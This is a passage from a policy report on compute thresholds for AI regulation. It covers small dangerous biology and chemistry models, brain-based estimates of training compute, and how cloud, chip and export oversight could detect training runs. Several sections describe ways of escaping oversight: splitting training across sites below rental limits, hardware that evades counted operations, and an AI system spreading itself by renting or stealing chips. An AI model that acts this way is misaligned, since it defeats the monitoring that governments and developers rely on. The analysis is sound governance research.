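The Evo figures come from applying the formula based on model size to the published parameter counts and data, and that formula is approximate for Evo's unusual architecture. All five models were trained with less than 10^25 FLOP, so none would have attracted attention for its compute without a separate threshold.

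Size is a poor guide to what these models can do. In *Generative design of novel bacteriophages with genome language models* (2025), King and colleagues used Evo 1 and Evo 2 to write complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, after further training the models on related viruses. They built several hundred of the designs in the laboratory, and 16 worked. These viruses do not infect people, and making and testing them took expert skill, so the experiment is not evidence that the models can design a weapon. It does show that a model well below the executive order's threshold can help design a working virus. By contrast, Hooker saw no sign that xTrimoPGLM, which is well above the threshold, was unusually risky.

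Chemistry models need even less compute. In *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery*, Urbina and colleagues (2022) changed a company's small drug-design model to reward toxicity instead of penalising it. In under six hours on an in-house server, the model generated 40,000 molecules, including the nerve agent VX. Nobody made any of the molecules, which is harder than designing them. The executive order's lower threshold would not have applied however much compute the model used, because it was not trained on biological sequences.

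A biological model's danger depends more on what it learns from than on how long it trains. Evo 2's developers left out the genomes of viruses that infect humans, animals and plants, which reduced the danger with little effect on training compute. In *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, Black and colleagues (2025) trained Evo 2 further on sequences from 110 viruses that infect humans, and its predictions improved even on related viruses it had not seen. Under the European one-third rule, a modifier of Evo 2 would have to use about 7 × 10^23 FLOP before the Commission treated the result as a separate model, and the rule probably doesn't cover Evo 2 because it applies only to general-purpose models. Neither the original nor the modified version comes close to the 10^26 FLOP threshold in California, New York and Illinois.

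## A new way of learning that needs far less compute

The small models discussed above either took their ability from a larger model or learned one narrow subject. A harder case for a threshold is a general model that learns by a method unlike today's and becomes dangerous with little training compute of its own. Nobody has published such a method. The scaling laws behind the thresholds describe today's neural networks, so they can't be used to forecast how a model trained this way would perform. The main reason to think such a method could exist is the human brain, which learns languages, trades and sciences from a single lifetime of experience.

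### Compute in a human lifetime

The brain comparison multiplies an estimate of the brain's speed, in FLOP/s, by the number of seconds a person spends learning. The usual source for the speed is *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020), written for the foundation Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and compared four estimation methods. He thought it "more likely than not" that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough to perform tasks as well as the brain does. The peak speed of a single H100 chip is almost exactly 10^15 FLOP/s.

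People often quote a range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s beside this figure, but that range comes from only one of the four methods, the one that counts signals between brain cells. The brain has 10^14 to 10^15 connections (synapses), and each passes on a signal between once every ten seconds and once a second, which makes 10^13 to 10^15 signals per second. Carlsmith allowed 1 to 100 FLOP to reproduce the effect of each signal. Multiplying the low figures gives 10^13 FLOP/s, and multiplying the high ones gives 10^17.

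Thirty years is about 10^9 seconds, so at 10^15 FLOP/s a person's brain uses about 10^24 FLOP by age 30, with a range of 10^22 to 10^26. Ajeya Cotra, who built a well-known forecast of AI progress on Carlsmith's work, centred one of her estimates on the same figure. According to *Brain-inspired AGI and the "lifetime anchor"* by Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of brain-like AI, she then multiplied this figure by a factor centred on 1,000, because engineers' first attempt would probably use compute much less efficiently than the brain.

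| Assumed speed of the brain | Thirty years of learning | Compared with the legal numbers | With Cotra's factor of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 FLOP/s | 10^22 FLOP | Below all of them | 10^25 FLOP, level with the European threshold |
| 10^15 FLOP/s | 10^24 FLOP | Above 10^23, below 10^25 and 10^26 | 10^27 FLOP, above all of them |
| 10^17 FLOP/s | 10^26 FLOP | Above 10^25, level with 10^26 | 10^29 FLOP, above all of them |

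On the middle estimate, a machine that learned as efficiently as a person would reach adult ability with a tenth of the compute set by the European threshold and a hundredth of that set by the American ones. The training run would cost about $700,000 at the 2024 prices that Heim and Koessler used. If the first machine of this kind is 1,000 times less efficient than a person, its training would exceed every threshold in force. Whether it would exceed the thresholds therefore depends mostly on how efficiently it learns, for which there is no direct evidence.

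### What the comparison leaves out

A lifetime count starts at birth, so it leaves out evolution. *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (Byrnes, 2023) describes, and mostly rejects, the view that evolution filled the brain with finely tuned machinery, as if a learning program had trained for millions of lifetimes. On this view, engineers would have to repeat much of that work. Byrnes replies that the design must fit into the human genome, which is small, and that a small team could find the remaining settings by trial and error. The genome does limit the length of the design, but even a short design can take a lot of searching to find.

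The laws mostly leave out the compute used in this search. Suppose a company makes 1,000 trial runs of 10^24 FLOP each to find the method, then trains its finished model with one more run of the same size, using about 10^27 FLOP in total. The European Commission would count only 10^24 because it excludes failed experiments, and the American state laws count only the model's original training run and later changes to it. The uncounted trial runs are the part of the computation that most resembles evolution. Once the company published the method or someone stole it, everybody else could skip the search.

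Converting the brain's activity into FLOP is also uncertain. In a comment on *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, a critic accepts about 10^14 signals per second as the best middle estimate but objects that very few connections are active at any moment. Ordinary AI chips are built for dense blocks of arithmetic and run such sparse networks badly, so a chip that nominally matches the brain's speed might do much less useful work.

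The comparison at least suggests that today's developers are not short of compute. Training DeepSeek-V3 took about three times the middle estimate for a human lifetime, and training GPT-4 took about twenty times. If these models still lack something that people have, it may be a better way of learning.

### Byrnes: general intelligence on a few chips

*Foom & Doom 1* (Byrnes, 2025) makes the most detailed case for a sudden change of this kind. Byrnes believes that language models will never become artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means a system that could, for example, found a company and build it to $1 billion a year in revenue without human help. He expects a different method, modelled on how the brain learns, to produce AGI in "probably 5 to 25 years". His main evidence is the cortex, the brain's outer layer, which he regards as a fairly uniform learning system that starts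 out nearly blank. Nobody knows how it works, so he concludes that AI researchers have yet to discover at least one powerful way of learning.

His compute estimate starts from Carlsmith's count of signals but uses the lower half of the range and only one FLOP per signal. That gives 10^14 FLOP/s, about the speed of a high-end gaming card from 2022, and he calls this a very conservative upper bound. He would lower it further, perhaps a hundredfold, because engineers would copy the brain's method without simulating its cells. He compares this to emulating the Super Nintendo, a 1990 games console that ran at 3 megahertz. Ordinary emulators played its games well on 25-megahertz computers, while one that reproduced the console exactly struggled on a 3-gigahertz machine. He admits he offers no justification for the factor of 100.

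In *Foom & Doom 1*, he guesses that training such a system from scratch would take 1,000 times less compute than language models took in 2022. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, so the new system would need about 2 × 10^22. He expects researchers to use something like ten H100s for a couple of weeks. At 50% utilisation, that comes to about 6 × 10^21 FLOP, which is 1/17 of the Commission's indicator for general-purpose models, 1/1,700 of the European threshold and 1/17,000 of the American ones. Tens of thousands of people and organisations could afford that much computing.

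Byrnes also expects the change to be fast. Language models learn by imitating human text, which quickly brings them close to existing human knowledge and then stops helping. A brain-like system would have to work things out for itself, as DeepMind's AlphaZero did with chess and Go. Byrnes thinks most of the difficulty is in building a system capable enough for anyone to notice. He guesses that developers would then need between zero and 30 person-years of work, and at most about two years, to reach superintelligence (ability far beyond any human's). He also doubts that they would release a product on the way. If he is right, regulators would have no earlier, weaker version on the market to learn from.

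A brain-like system would also keep learning while it worked. The counting rules were not designed for this. One copy running at 10^14 FLOP/s would need more than 3,000 years to accumulate 10^25 FLOP. But Byrnes points out that copies could merge what they had learned. If the law counted learning on the job as training, a million copies that did so would together pass the European threshold in 28 hours and the American ones in 12 days. The Commission's general rule, which includes all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities, seems to cover this learning. The state laws count modifications that the developer applies, so a developer could argue that they do not cover a system that changes itself on a customer's computer.

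Byrnes presents these numbers as guesses. In 2023 he was 75% confident that one gaming computer could run a human-level system at human speed, and he listed ways in which he might be wrong by a factor of 1,000 or more. He thought the most likely was that researchers would miss an important principle that the brain uses and make up for it with brute-force computation. Another researcher, Jacob Cannell, told him that training would take about 1,000 chips because of the memory required. That would make the project more expensive, but 1,000 H100s running for two weeks at 50% utilisation would perform only 6 × 10^23 FLOP, far below the European threshold. They would perform fewer if they spent much of that time waiting for memory.

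### LeCun: a different design that may need more data

Yann LeCun, a neural network pioneer and for many years Meta's chief AI scientist, also argues that language models will not reach human-level intelligence. He is therefore often grouped with people like Byrnes, but his argument has different consequences for a threshold.

In his 2022 paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, LeCun proposed that machines should first learn a world model, an internal simulation that predicts what will happen next and how the machine's own actions would change it. They would learn it largely by watching, for example from video. The model would predict a simplified description of the next frame instead of every pixel, leaving out unimportant details that can't be predicted, such as the movement of leaves. The machine could then plan by simulating possible actions and choosing the one that best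 meets its goals.

He often argues that a teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours, while companies have trained self-driving cars on vastly more data. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* (2026) gives the good reply that the teenager has had almost two decades of general training before the first lesson. This weakens the driving example as evidence of a missing learning method, but it doesn't change the lifetime estimate of 10^24 FLOP, which already includes those two decades.

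LeCun's other main argument is that text contains too little information to train a machine that must understand the physical world. In a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, he estimated that a four-year-old has taken in about 10^15 bytes through the eyes, some fifty times as much as the text used to train a large language model. Developers who agreed with him would train on enormous amounts of video, and their training runs could well use as much compute as today's or more. He also expects progress toward human-level AI to be gradual, with no single moment of discovery.

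Compute thresholds could therefore keep working even if LeCun is right about language models. The formula based on parameters and tokens would need replacing, but the one based on chips and hours would still apply. The definitions around the threshold would cause more trouble. The Commission's indicator for a general-purpose model requires the model to generate language, or images or video from text. A world model that only steers robots does neither, so its developer could not tell from the indicator whether the Act's rules for general-purpose models apply.

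### Whether developers would scale up a better method

The usual reply to Byrnes is that developers would use a more efficient method in large training runs too, so the first very capable systems would still need a great deal of compute. Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress likely spurs more spending on compute, not less* makes an economic version of this argument. It responds to commentators who predicted, after DeepSeek's success with cheap training, that AI companies would buy fewer chips. Epoch AI argues that better methods make large runs more rewarding and also make AI services cheaper, so customers use more of them in place of other things, including human labour.

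Whether total spending rises depends on how readily buyers substitute AI for other things. If AI can replace much human work, a lower price moves a growing share of the economy's spending toward it, but if people want only a limited amount of AI, a lower price just saves them money. Epoch AI's evidence for a rise is that spending on AI chips grew more than a thousandfold while the compute needed for a given level of pre-training performance fell about threefold a year. It also notes that computing equipment grew to about 1% of American GDP by 2000 as it became cheaper, but that its share then shrank, probably because most buyers already had what they needed. Epoch AI accepts that the same could happen to AI if the technology is close to its limits.

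The economic argument is persuasive about total spending, but whether a threshold works depends on the size of individual training runs and the order in which they happen. The industry could spend ten times as much on chips and use nearly all of them to serve customers. A small group could also build the first dangerous system on ten chips, a month before the large companies scale up the method.

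In a reply to *Foom & Doom 1*, the researcher Ryan Greenblatt argues that before anyone has the efficient version of a new method, they will have one that is perhaps 1,000 times less efficient than the brain. He thinks developers will combine this version with language models and imitation of human text, because that brings useful results sooner. He expects someone to use a much bigger cluster to train a system that automates large parts of AI research more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming card. He adds that the core of today's language models would fit into a 30-page guide, yet getting from that core to the present models took many years of research.

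Byrnes had already answered part of this in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*. Researchers run far more experiments on small clusters than on large ones, so a start-up or university group may well find the method first. It might then push the method to human level on the machines it already had, since adapting it to a giant cluster and persuading investors to pay for one would take longer. This is plausible only if the early version looks unimpressive. A method that was clearly better than language models at something valuable would attract money and chips very quickly, and its next training run would be large.

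A University of Chicago team reports in Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* that the largest past algorithmic advances needed a lot of compute to develop and validate, and that researchers could not just scale them up from small versions. In a reply, a critic notes that the final runs in the papers concerned used only around 10^19 FLOP, and that careful work on small models might have predicted the gains. One H100 at 50% utilisation performs 10^19 FLOP in under six hours. These advances took a lot of compute by the standards of their day, but a regulator watching for runs of 10^23 FLOP or more would have missed them all.

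### The transformer and AlphaGo Zero as tests

Two systems from 2017 offer a partial test. The first is the Transformer, which Google researchers introduced in *Attention Is All You Need*. The paper estimates that its larger translation model used about 2.3 × 10^19 FLOP, training for three and a half days on eight chips. The model beat the best earlier system for translating English into French, which combined several models and had used about 50 times as much compute. A more efficient method thus appeared in a very small run, as Byrnes would expect.

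Developers then scaled it up. GPT-3, in 2020, took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP to train. GPT-4, which OpenAI trained mostly in 2022, took about 2 × 10^25, nearly a million times as much as the 2017 original. The abilities that worry lawmakers appeared in the models trained with the most compute. A threshold of 10^23 FLOP set in 2017 would not have covered the invention, but it would have covered GPT-3 three years later. Epoch AI's point about spending held in this case.

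The Transformer is a weak guide to a brain-like method, though. It changed the network's architecture but not the basic way of learning, and its advantage over older networks was much smaller in small runs than in large ones. Byrnes's hypothetical method would learn in a different way and would work well on a few chips.

AlphaGo Zero is closer to what Byrnes has in mind, because it learned from its own play. As Greenblatt himself notes, one version went from the level of roughly the thousandth-best human player to somewhat above the best in about 25 hours of training. That fits Byrnes's picture of AI passing quickly through the human range. But computer Go as a whole took many years to cover the same range, and AlphaGo Zero needed a lot of compute. Its 29 million training games, at about 200 moves each and 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP per move, come to roughly 3 × 10^23 FLOP, over 10,000 times what the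 Transformer took in the same year. In 2019 the programmer David Wu reported that his open-source KataGo had overtaken a leading reproduction of DeepMind's method with about a fiftieth of the computation.

In both cases, a compute threshold of 10^23 would have covered the first very strong system. Two cases are too few to rely on, and in both the developers belonged to large companies that could afford to scale up. Still, they suggest that Greenblatt's order of events, in which a large, wasteful version comes before a small, efficient one, is normal.

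### The conditions for each side

Both arguments can be put in terms of two quantities. One is the training compute, L, that the new method needs for a dangerous ability once researchers have made it efficient. The other is the factor, m, by which the first successful version exceeds L. A threshold T catches that first version if

L × m > T

If L is 10^24 FLOP, the middle estimate for a human lifetime, m must exceed 10 for the system to cross the European threshold and 100 for it to cross those of the American states. Greenblatt's and Cotra's factor of 1,000 is enough for both. If L is 6 × 10^21, as in Byrnes's picture of ten H100s, m must exceed 1,700 for the European threshold and 17,000 for the American ones, so a factor of 1,000 is too small. The disagreement over the brain's efficiency therefore matters as much as the disagreement over scaling up.

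A compute threshold fails completely only if the first dangerous version of the new method needs little compute and there is also little time between the first sign of the method and the danger. If the method needs little compute but takes ten years to mature, lawmakers can see weaker versions and change the law. If it matures in weeks but only on a giant cluster, the threshold applies, and the developer must notify or test before anyone outside knows what the model can do. Heim and Koessler's defence of thresholds assumes that the time between first sign and danger will not be short.

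A threshold that covers the first system will not cover its successors for long. If L is 10^24, m is 1,000, and efficiency improves sixfold a year, the requirement falls from 10^27 FLOP to the American thresholds in 1.3 years and to the European one in 2.6. A young method might well improve faster.

Lowering the threshold isn't a workable protection against Byrnes's scenario, because it would have to fall below 6 × 10^21 FLOP, where it would apply to a large share of ordinary machine-learning research. Byrnes thinks that regulating people who experiment with small models and publish the results is too unlikely to be worth discussing. A drafter who takes his scenario seriously should look for other protections against it and set the threshold for the cases it can catch.

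### Hardware that does not count in FLOP

A new method might also run on new hardware, and then the unit that laws use to measure compute would become a problem. Executive Order 14110 and the three state laws count "integer or floating-point operations", so they include arithmetic on whole numbers. The EU's threshold mentions only floating-point operations, which Article 3 of the AI Act defines as any mathematical operation or assignment involving floating-point numbers.

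Neuromorphic chips imitate the brain by placing memory and computation together and by doing work only when an artificial neuron sends a signal. Byrnes quotes Cannell, who argues for building them because an ordinary AI chip can calculate about 1,000 times faster than it can fetch numbers from its memory. Many neuromorphic chips are still digital. When a signal arrives at a neuron on Intel's Loihi 2, for example, the chip adds a whole number to a stored total. That is an integer operation, which the American laws cover but the EU's threshold, read literally, does not.

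Even where the law covers neuromorphic chips, training on them can involve far fewer counted operations than training on ordinary chips. Suppose that only 1% of a network's connections are active at each step. A graphics chip that multiplies every connection, active or not, might perform 10^26 operations in training. A neuromorphic chip that skips the inactive connections would perform about 10^24 and produce the same model. The developer using the graphics chip would be at the American thresholds, while the other would be at about a hundredth of them.

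Analogue chips are harder to fit into the definition. In a common design, the chip stores each parameter as the electrical conductance of a cell in a grid. It applies voltages to the rows, each cell passes a current equal to its voltage times its conductance, and the currents in each column add up on the wire. A grid of 256 by 256 cells does in one step what would take a digital chip about 131,000 multiplications and additions. Integers and floating-point numbers exist only at the grid's edges, where converters turn currents back into digits. A developer could argue that only those conversions and the remaining digital steps count, which might be less than a hundredth of the operations a digital chip would need.

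A court might reject that argument, because the purpose of these laws is to measure the scale of training. It would still have to decide how to count the compute. If the developer trained an ordinary language model on analogue hardware, the Commission's formula of 6 × parameters × tokens would still work, because it does not depend on the hardware. But no such formula exists for a network that learns in a new way.

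This danger is still distant. Developers mostly use analogue chips to run finished models, because training needs many small, precise adjustments that the chips' noisy cells handle poorly. Intel's largest neuromorphic system, Hala Point, announced in 2024, performs up to 2 × 10^16 operations a second. At that rate, it would take about 16 years to perform 10^25 operations.

Lawmakers can still easily close most of the gap by counting integer or floating-point operations "or the number of such operations that a digital computer would need to carry out the same mathematical steps". If the rule instead counted the operations needed to simulate the device, the total could be hundreds of times higher, as with the exact copy of the Super Nintendo. Even the better wording works only when someone can write down the mathematical steps. For hardware that learns the way brain tissue does, an expert would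 face the same problem as Carlsmith, whose signal-counting method left a range of four orders of magnitude, while the European and American thresholds are only one order of magnitude apart.

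## What cloud and chip oversight could still see

A compute threshold relies mainly on developers to report their own training runs, but governments can also get information from the hardware. Almost every large run uses chips from a handful of suppliers, installed in data centres that draw a lot of power and often belong to a company that rents them out. Officials with records of chip sales, power use and rentals can check a developer's report or find a developer that never filed one. This works only if the run needs enough chips to stand out from other computing work.

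### How many chips a run needs

In training, an H100 might average 40% of its peak speed, or about 4 × 10^14 useful FLOP/s. Over 100 days (8.64 million seconds), one chip contributes about 3.5 × 10^21 FLOP. Dividing a run's training compute by that figure gives the number of chips needed to finish it in 100 days.

| Training compute (FLOP) | H100s for a 100-day run | Share of the world's running AI chips | Power draw |
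|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 | 29,000 | 0.18% | 32 MW |
| 10^25 | 2,900 | 0.018% | 3.2 MW |
| 10^24 | 290 | 0.0018% | 320 kW |
| 10^23 | 29 | 0.00018% | 32 kW |

The last two columns use estimates from Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Chip makers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, and about 16 million of them were running if installation takes three months. If it takes six, 12 million were running, and every share in the table rises by a third. OpenAI's data centres had 1.9 gigawatts of capacity for about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, or 1.1 kilowatts each, though actual H100s probably need a little more.

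Even a run of 10^26 FLOP would occupy less than 2% of OpenAI's chips for 100 days. Epoch AI puts Anthropic at a million H100-equivalents or more and xAI at 600,000 to 700,000. It guesses that the AI labs inside Google and Meta each use roughly half of their parent company's chips. Together these five labs probably had less than half of the world's running chips. The rest, more than 8 million H100-equivalents, handled work such as recommending videos, generating images, modelling proteins and running open-weight models for customers. That is enough for about 280 runs of 10^26 FLOP at the same time, or 28,000 runs of 10^24 FLOP.

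A customer who reserves 29,000 linked chips for three months is rare enough for a cloud company or a government to ask what they are for. An order of 2,900 chips is still large, but plenty of ordinary firms buy on that scale, so size alone proves little. A run on 290 chips is hard to tell apart from normal business. Most universities have at most a few hundred AI chips, according to *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, an autumn 2024 essay by the policy writer Dean Ball in Hyperdimensional. A 10^24 run would keep such a university's machines busy for a term. The 29 chips in the bottom row fit into four servers.

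The runs also get harder to find each year. The world's stock of AI computing capacity tripled in 2025, and Epoch AI expects similar growth in 2026, so a run of fixed size would take up only a third of the share it did a year earlier. The Epoch AI author expects OpenAI and Anthropic to hold a growing part of the total, and in a simple illustration their share rises from 20% to about 80% within five years. On the same assumptions, the chips outside those two firms would still multiply nearly fiftyfold, which would limit the benefit to officials of having fewer large firms to watch. The author doubts that growth can continue at that pace without an economic transformation.

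### What the tools can single out

The table converts each tool's limit into a 100-day run on H100s at the same 4 × 10^14 useful FLOP/s.

| Tool | Status in early December 2026 | Smallest 100-day run it singles out |
|---|---|---|
| Reports on computing clusters above 10^20 FLOP/s (Executive Order 14110) | Revoked in January 2025 | 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP |
| Checks by cloud firms on customers who could train a covered model (California's SB 1047) | Vetoed in September 2024 | 10^26 FLOP, if one firm hosts the whole run |
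| Licences for foreign data centres that rent chips to companies based in China and other restricted countries | In force since November 19, 2026 | 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP, for those customers only |
| Chip location checks | Nvidia requires them of some foreign cloud firms; a bill is pending | None, since a chip's location does not reveal its use |

Cluster reporting was the bluntest form of this oversight. President Biden's order told companies to report any cluster whose theoretical peak exceeded 10^20 operations per second, which takes about 101,000 H100s. Such a cluster could perform 10^26 FLOP, the order's threshold for reporting a training run, in a month. A company with 30,000 chips could do the same in a little over three months, but would have had to report only the run. Cluster reporting therefore covered only the very largest sites. Lowering its threshold enough to include a 290-chip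 cluster would have required many universities to report.

Cloud companies know who their customers are and have records of the chips and hours each one uses. Training tends to keep chips busy around the clock, with heavy traffic between them, while demand from users rises and falls during the day. Lawmakers have therefore wanted cloud firms to verify their large customers, a practice banks call "know your customer". SB 1047 would have required this for any customer renting enough computing power to train a model the bill covered. SB 53, its successor, has no such requirement.

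The Commerce Department proposed a federal version in 2024, aimed at foreign customers training large models that might help with cyberattacks. Ball points out in Hyperdimensional that a cloud firm cannot know before training what a model will be able to do, and perhaps the developer cannot either. He expected the department to fall back on a compute threshold.

### Export controls and rented chips

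The customer checks now in force come from export law meant to keep advanced American chips away from China's military and AI industry. Since 2022 the Commerce Department has required licences to export the best AI chips to China. Chinese companies responded by renting the same chips in Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that these countries became some of the largest importers of American AI chips, far out of proportion to their economies. Ryan Fedasiuk of the Foundation for American Innovation told Hindustan Times, in *US curbs open up to scrutiny key pathway Chinese AI labs use*, that the White House has stated that the Chinese company Moonshot trained its Kimi K3 model on Nvidia servers in Thailand.

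In November 2026 the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a rule against this, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*. Anyone exporting advanced chips to a data centre, wherever it is, now needs a licence if they know the data centre will supply "significant" computing power to a company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. The rule also requires licences for all advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but exempts American-owned recipients that report to the government.

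"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is about 15,800, and 12 million TPP is about 760 H100s. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) gives about 750.

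The limit applies to computing speed, so a customer can do a large training run under it by taking longer. In 100 days, 760 H100s perform about 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP, and in a year almost 10^25, the European threshold. The final training run of DeepSeek's V3 took 2.79 million chip hours, or about five months on 760 chips. A Chinese company could therefore rent enough chips to repeat that run without its cloud provider needing a licence, but it could not do the experiments that came before the run in any reasonable time.

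To enforce the limit, the rule makes each seller responsible for knowing who its customers' customers are. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that exporters must keep records of the data centre's customer checks, including who owns or controls each customer. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) adds that if the data centre refuses to supply these records, the law presumes that the exporter knew of a prohibited use. A data centre that starts renting to restricted companies after the sale needs a licence at that point, and those already doing so have 90 days from November 19 to get one.

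These are the most detailed customer checks that any government has attached to AI chips, but they would catch few of the models that a compute threshold misses. An American, Indian or German start-up can rent 2,900 chips for any purpose without triggering them. The rule also exempts "commercial recommender systems", such as those that choose posts on social media. Epoch AI notes that these systems are large transformers, like language models. The chips might look much the same from outside in either case, so the exemption depends heavily on customers describing their use honestly.

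The rule's legal basis is open to dispute. BIS maintains that an October 2023 regulation had already barred this kind of rental, but Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls that claim contestable. Fedasiuk recalls that the department considered licensing computing power in the mid-2000s and that its lawyers concluded it had no authority to do so. The Remote Access Security Act, a bill in Congress, would explicitly give it that authority.

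### Locating chips, and the bills in Congress

Export controls also fail when smugglers get chips into China. The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive conceded on December 3 that smugglers had moved computers with Nvidia chips into China, and blamed a supply chain too complicated to track. Nvidia said in October that known diversion was insignificant compared with the capacity China already has. Going by the table of chips, though, even a small shipment could matter, since four servers are enough for a run of 10^23 FLOP and 37 for one of 10^24.

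A chip's response time can help to verify its location. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, which the chip signs with a secret key built into its hardware and returns. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 4 milliseconds or less, the chip must be within 400 kilometres of the server. Someone hiding the chip can delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away, but cannot make it seem closer.

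The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would require chip makers to track their advanced AI chips and tell the government if they suspect diversion. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), the draft allows inspections, company attestations and location signals of the kind just described. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says Nvidia's staff told him privately that the company could do it, but never put that in writing. A September study by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology found that location signals were also the cheapest option, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026).

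On its own initiative, Nvidia announced on November 30 that it would require certain cloud companies outside the United States to use its tracking technology, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*.

The sponsors of the Chip Security Act and two other chip bills want them included in the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill that Congress almost always passes. The AI OVERWATCH Act would give Congress a larger say in chip exports, and a revised text would permanently ban both sales of the most advanced chips to China and remote access to them. The MATCH Act would press allies such as the Netherlands and Japan to stop selling chipmaking equipment to China. None of the three bills was law in early December 2026.

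The full House had passed its version of the defense bill by mid-October, while the Senate's version came from its Armed Services Committee (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). All three proposals are in the Senate's version, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026), and the White House has offered changes without endorsing the proposals. The Republican Speaker and the Democratic leader in the House both support putting chip restrictions in the final text, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The head of an advocacy group that favours the bills put the chance of at least a couple of the measures passing at up to 65% (Marketplace, 2026, *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in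 chip sales*).

Opponents expect the controls to help China's own chip makers. In Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), a former congressman recalls voting in 1998 to put commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles. Foreign manufacturers then built satellites without American parts and advertised the fact. He points out that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier. If each Huawei chip did a third of the work of an H100, those shipments would support six simultaneous runs of 10^26 FLOP on hardware that Nvidia's tracking does not cover.

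Location checks would help enforce export controls, but a regulator would learn little from them about dangerous models. A chip in a licensed data centre in Texas reports the same location whether it is recommending films or training a model on viral genomes. The Chip Security Act would also not let anyone switch off a diverted chip. Foster plans a stricter bill for 2027 under which an advanced chip would have to verify a licence before it could connect. A government could attach conditions to that licence, including limits on how many chips may work together, which would bring chip controls much closer to the purpose of a compute threshold.

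### Experiments, training and mass use

A developer needs chips to find a method, train a model with it, and then run many copies of the model. Chip oversight reveals different things at each stage.

The threshold laws apply to one model at a time, so they mostly leave out experiments. Chip records include them, because a chip is in use whatever it computes. For a company like OpenAI, which devoted about half its capacity to research and development in 2025, such records could show that research was growing even when training runs were not. A small group would be much harder to spot. Suppose it needs 1,000 trials to find a new method, each taking ten H100s for two weeks. The trials add up to 140,000 chip-days, a thousand times as many as the final run, yet a group with 290 chips could finish them in 16 months. Its cloud provider would see a mid-sized customer running many short jobs, as hundreds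 of other machine-learning teams do.

Mass use is the easiest stage to observe. If one copy of a human-level system needs one H100, in line with the middle estimate of the brain's speed, a million copies need a million chips, which is about 6% of the world's running stock and would draw more than a gigawatt. No small group could assemble that many unnoticed, and most of the chips would belong to companies that a government can easily contact. If each copy needs only 10^14 FLOP/s, which Byrnes takes as an upper bound, ten copies fit on a chip, but a million copies still need 100,000 chips.

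A single copy of the model needs one chip, so the benefit of limiting an operator's chips depends on how harm grows with the number of copies. Some harmful projects can be divided evenly among copies, as labour can be among workers. A project that takes one copy W years then takes N copies W / N years. A campaign of attacks that needs 1,000 copy-years would take nearly three and a half years on 290 chips, but less than nine hours on a million. Keeping dangerous operators to a few hundred chips therefore gives defenders years to find and repair weaknesses. This large benefit does not require anyone to know how the model learned.

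Other harms need very little work from the model. Someone who wants instructions for a pathogen, or one serious flaw in widely used software, may need only a few good answers, so limits on scale would hardly hinder them. Such limits would also do little in Byrnes's scenario. He guesses that going from a noticeable system to superintelligence takes at most 30 person-years of work, which 29 chips running one copy each would do in about a year (the bottom row of the table).

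Chip oversight could help against an AI system that tried to spread by itself. The system would have to rent or steal other people's chips, whose owners pay for the electricity and may notice strange use. Customer checks would make it harder to rent chips under a false name. These protections would strengthen as the system grew, since it would need only a few chips at first.

Control over scale is useful even if a single copy of a model is dangerous, because it limits how fast the danger grows. But it cannot prevent the first incident. For that, a government has to rely on protecting the model's weights, limiting who can query it, and guarding the materials and systems an attacker would need.

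### Training spread over many sites

A developer could also hide a large run by splitting it. Decentralised training uses chips in several data centres, or even on volunteers' machines, to build one model. In Hyperdimensional, Ball argues that this would make customer checks self-defeating. An evasive developer would learn from the rule exactly how much computing power it can rent from one place without questions, then divide the run into pieces below that amount, perhaps three or four, perhaps thousands.

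Splitting a training run across sites is difficult because the chips must keep their copies of the model in agreement. A model with 72 billion parameters takes up 144 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter, which takes 19 minutes to send over a 1 gigabit per second connection. If each training step takes ten seconds and the sites must exchange everything after every step, they spend 99% of their time waiting. Researchers avoid this by letting each site train its own copy for several hundred steps before the sites average their changes. With an exchange every 500 steps, the sites wait about 19% of the time. If they also send only the most important 1% of the changes, the wait becomes negligible. However, the copies drift apart between exchanges, which can make the training less effective.

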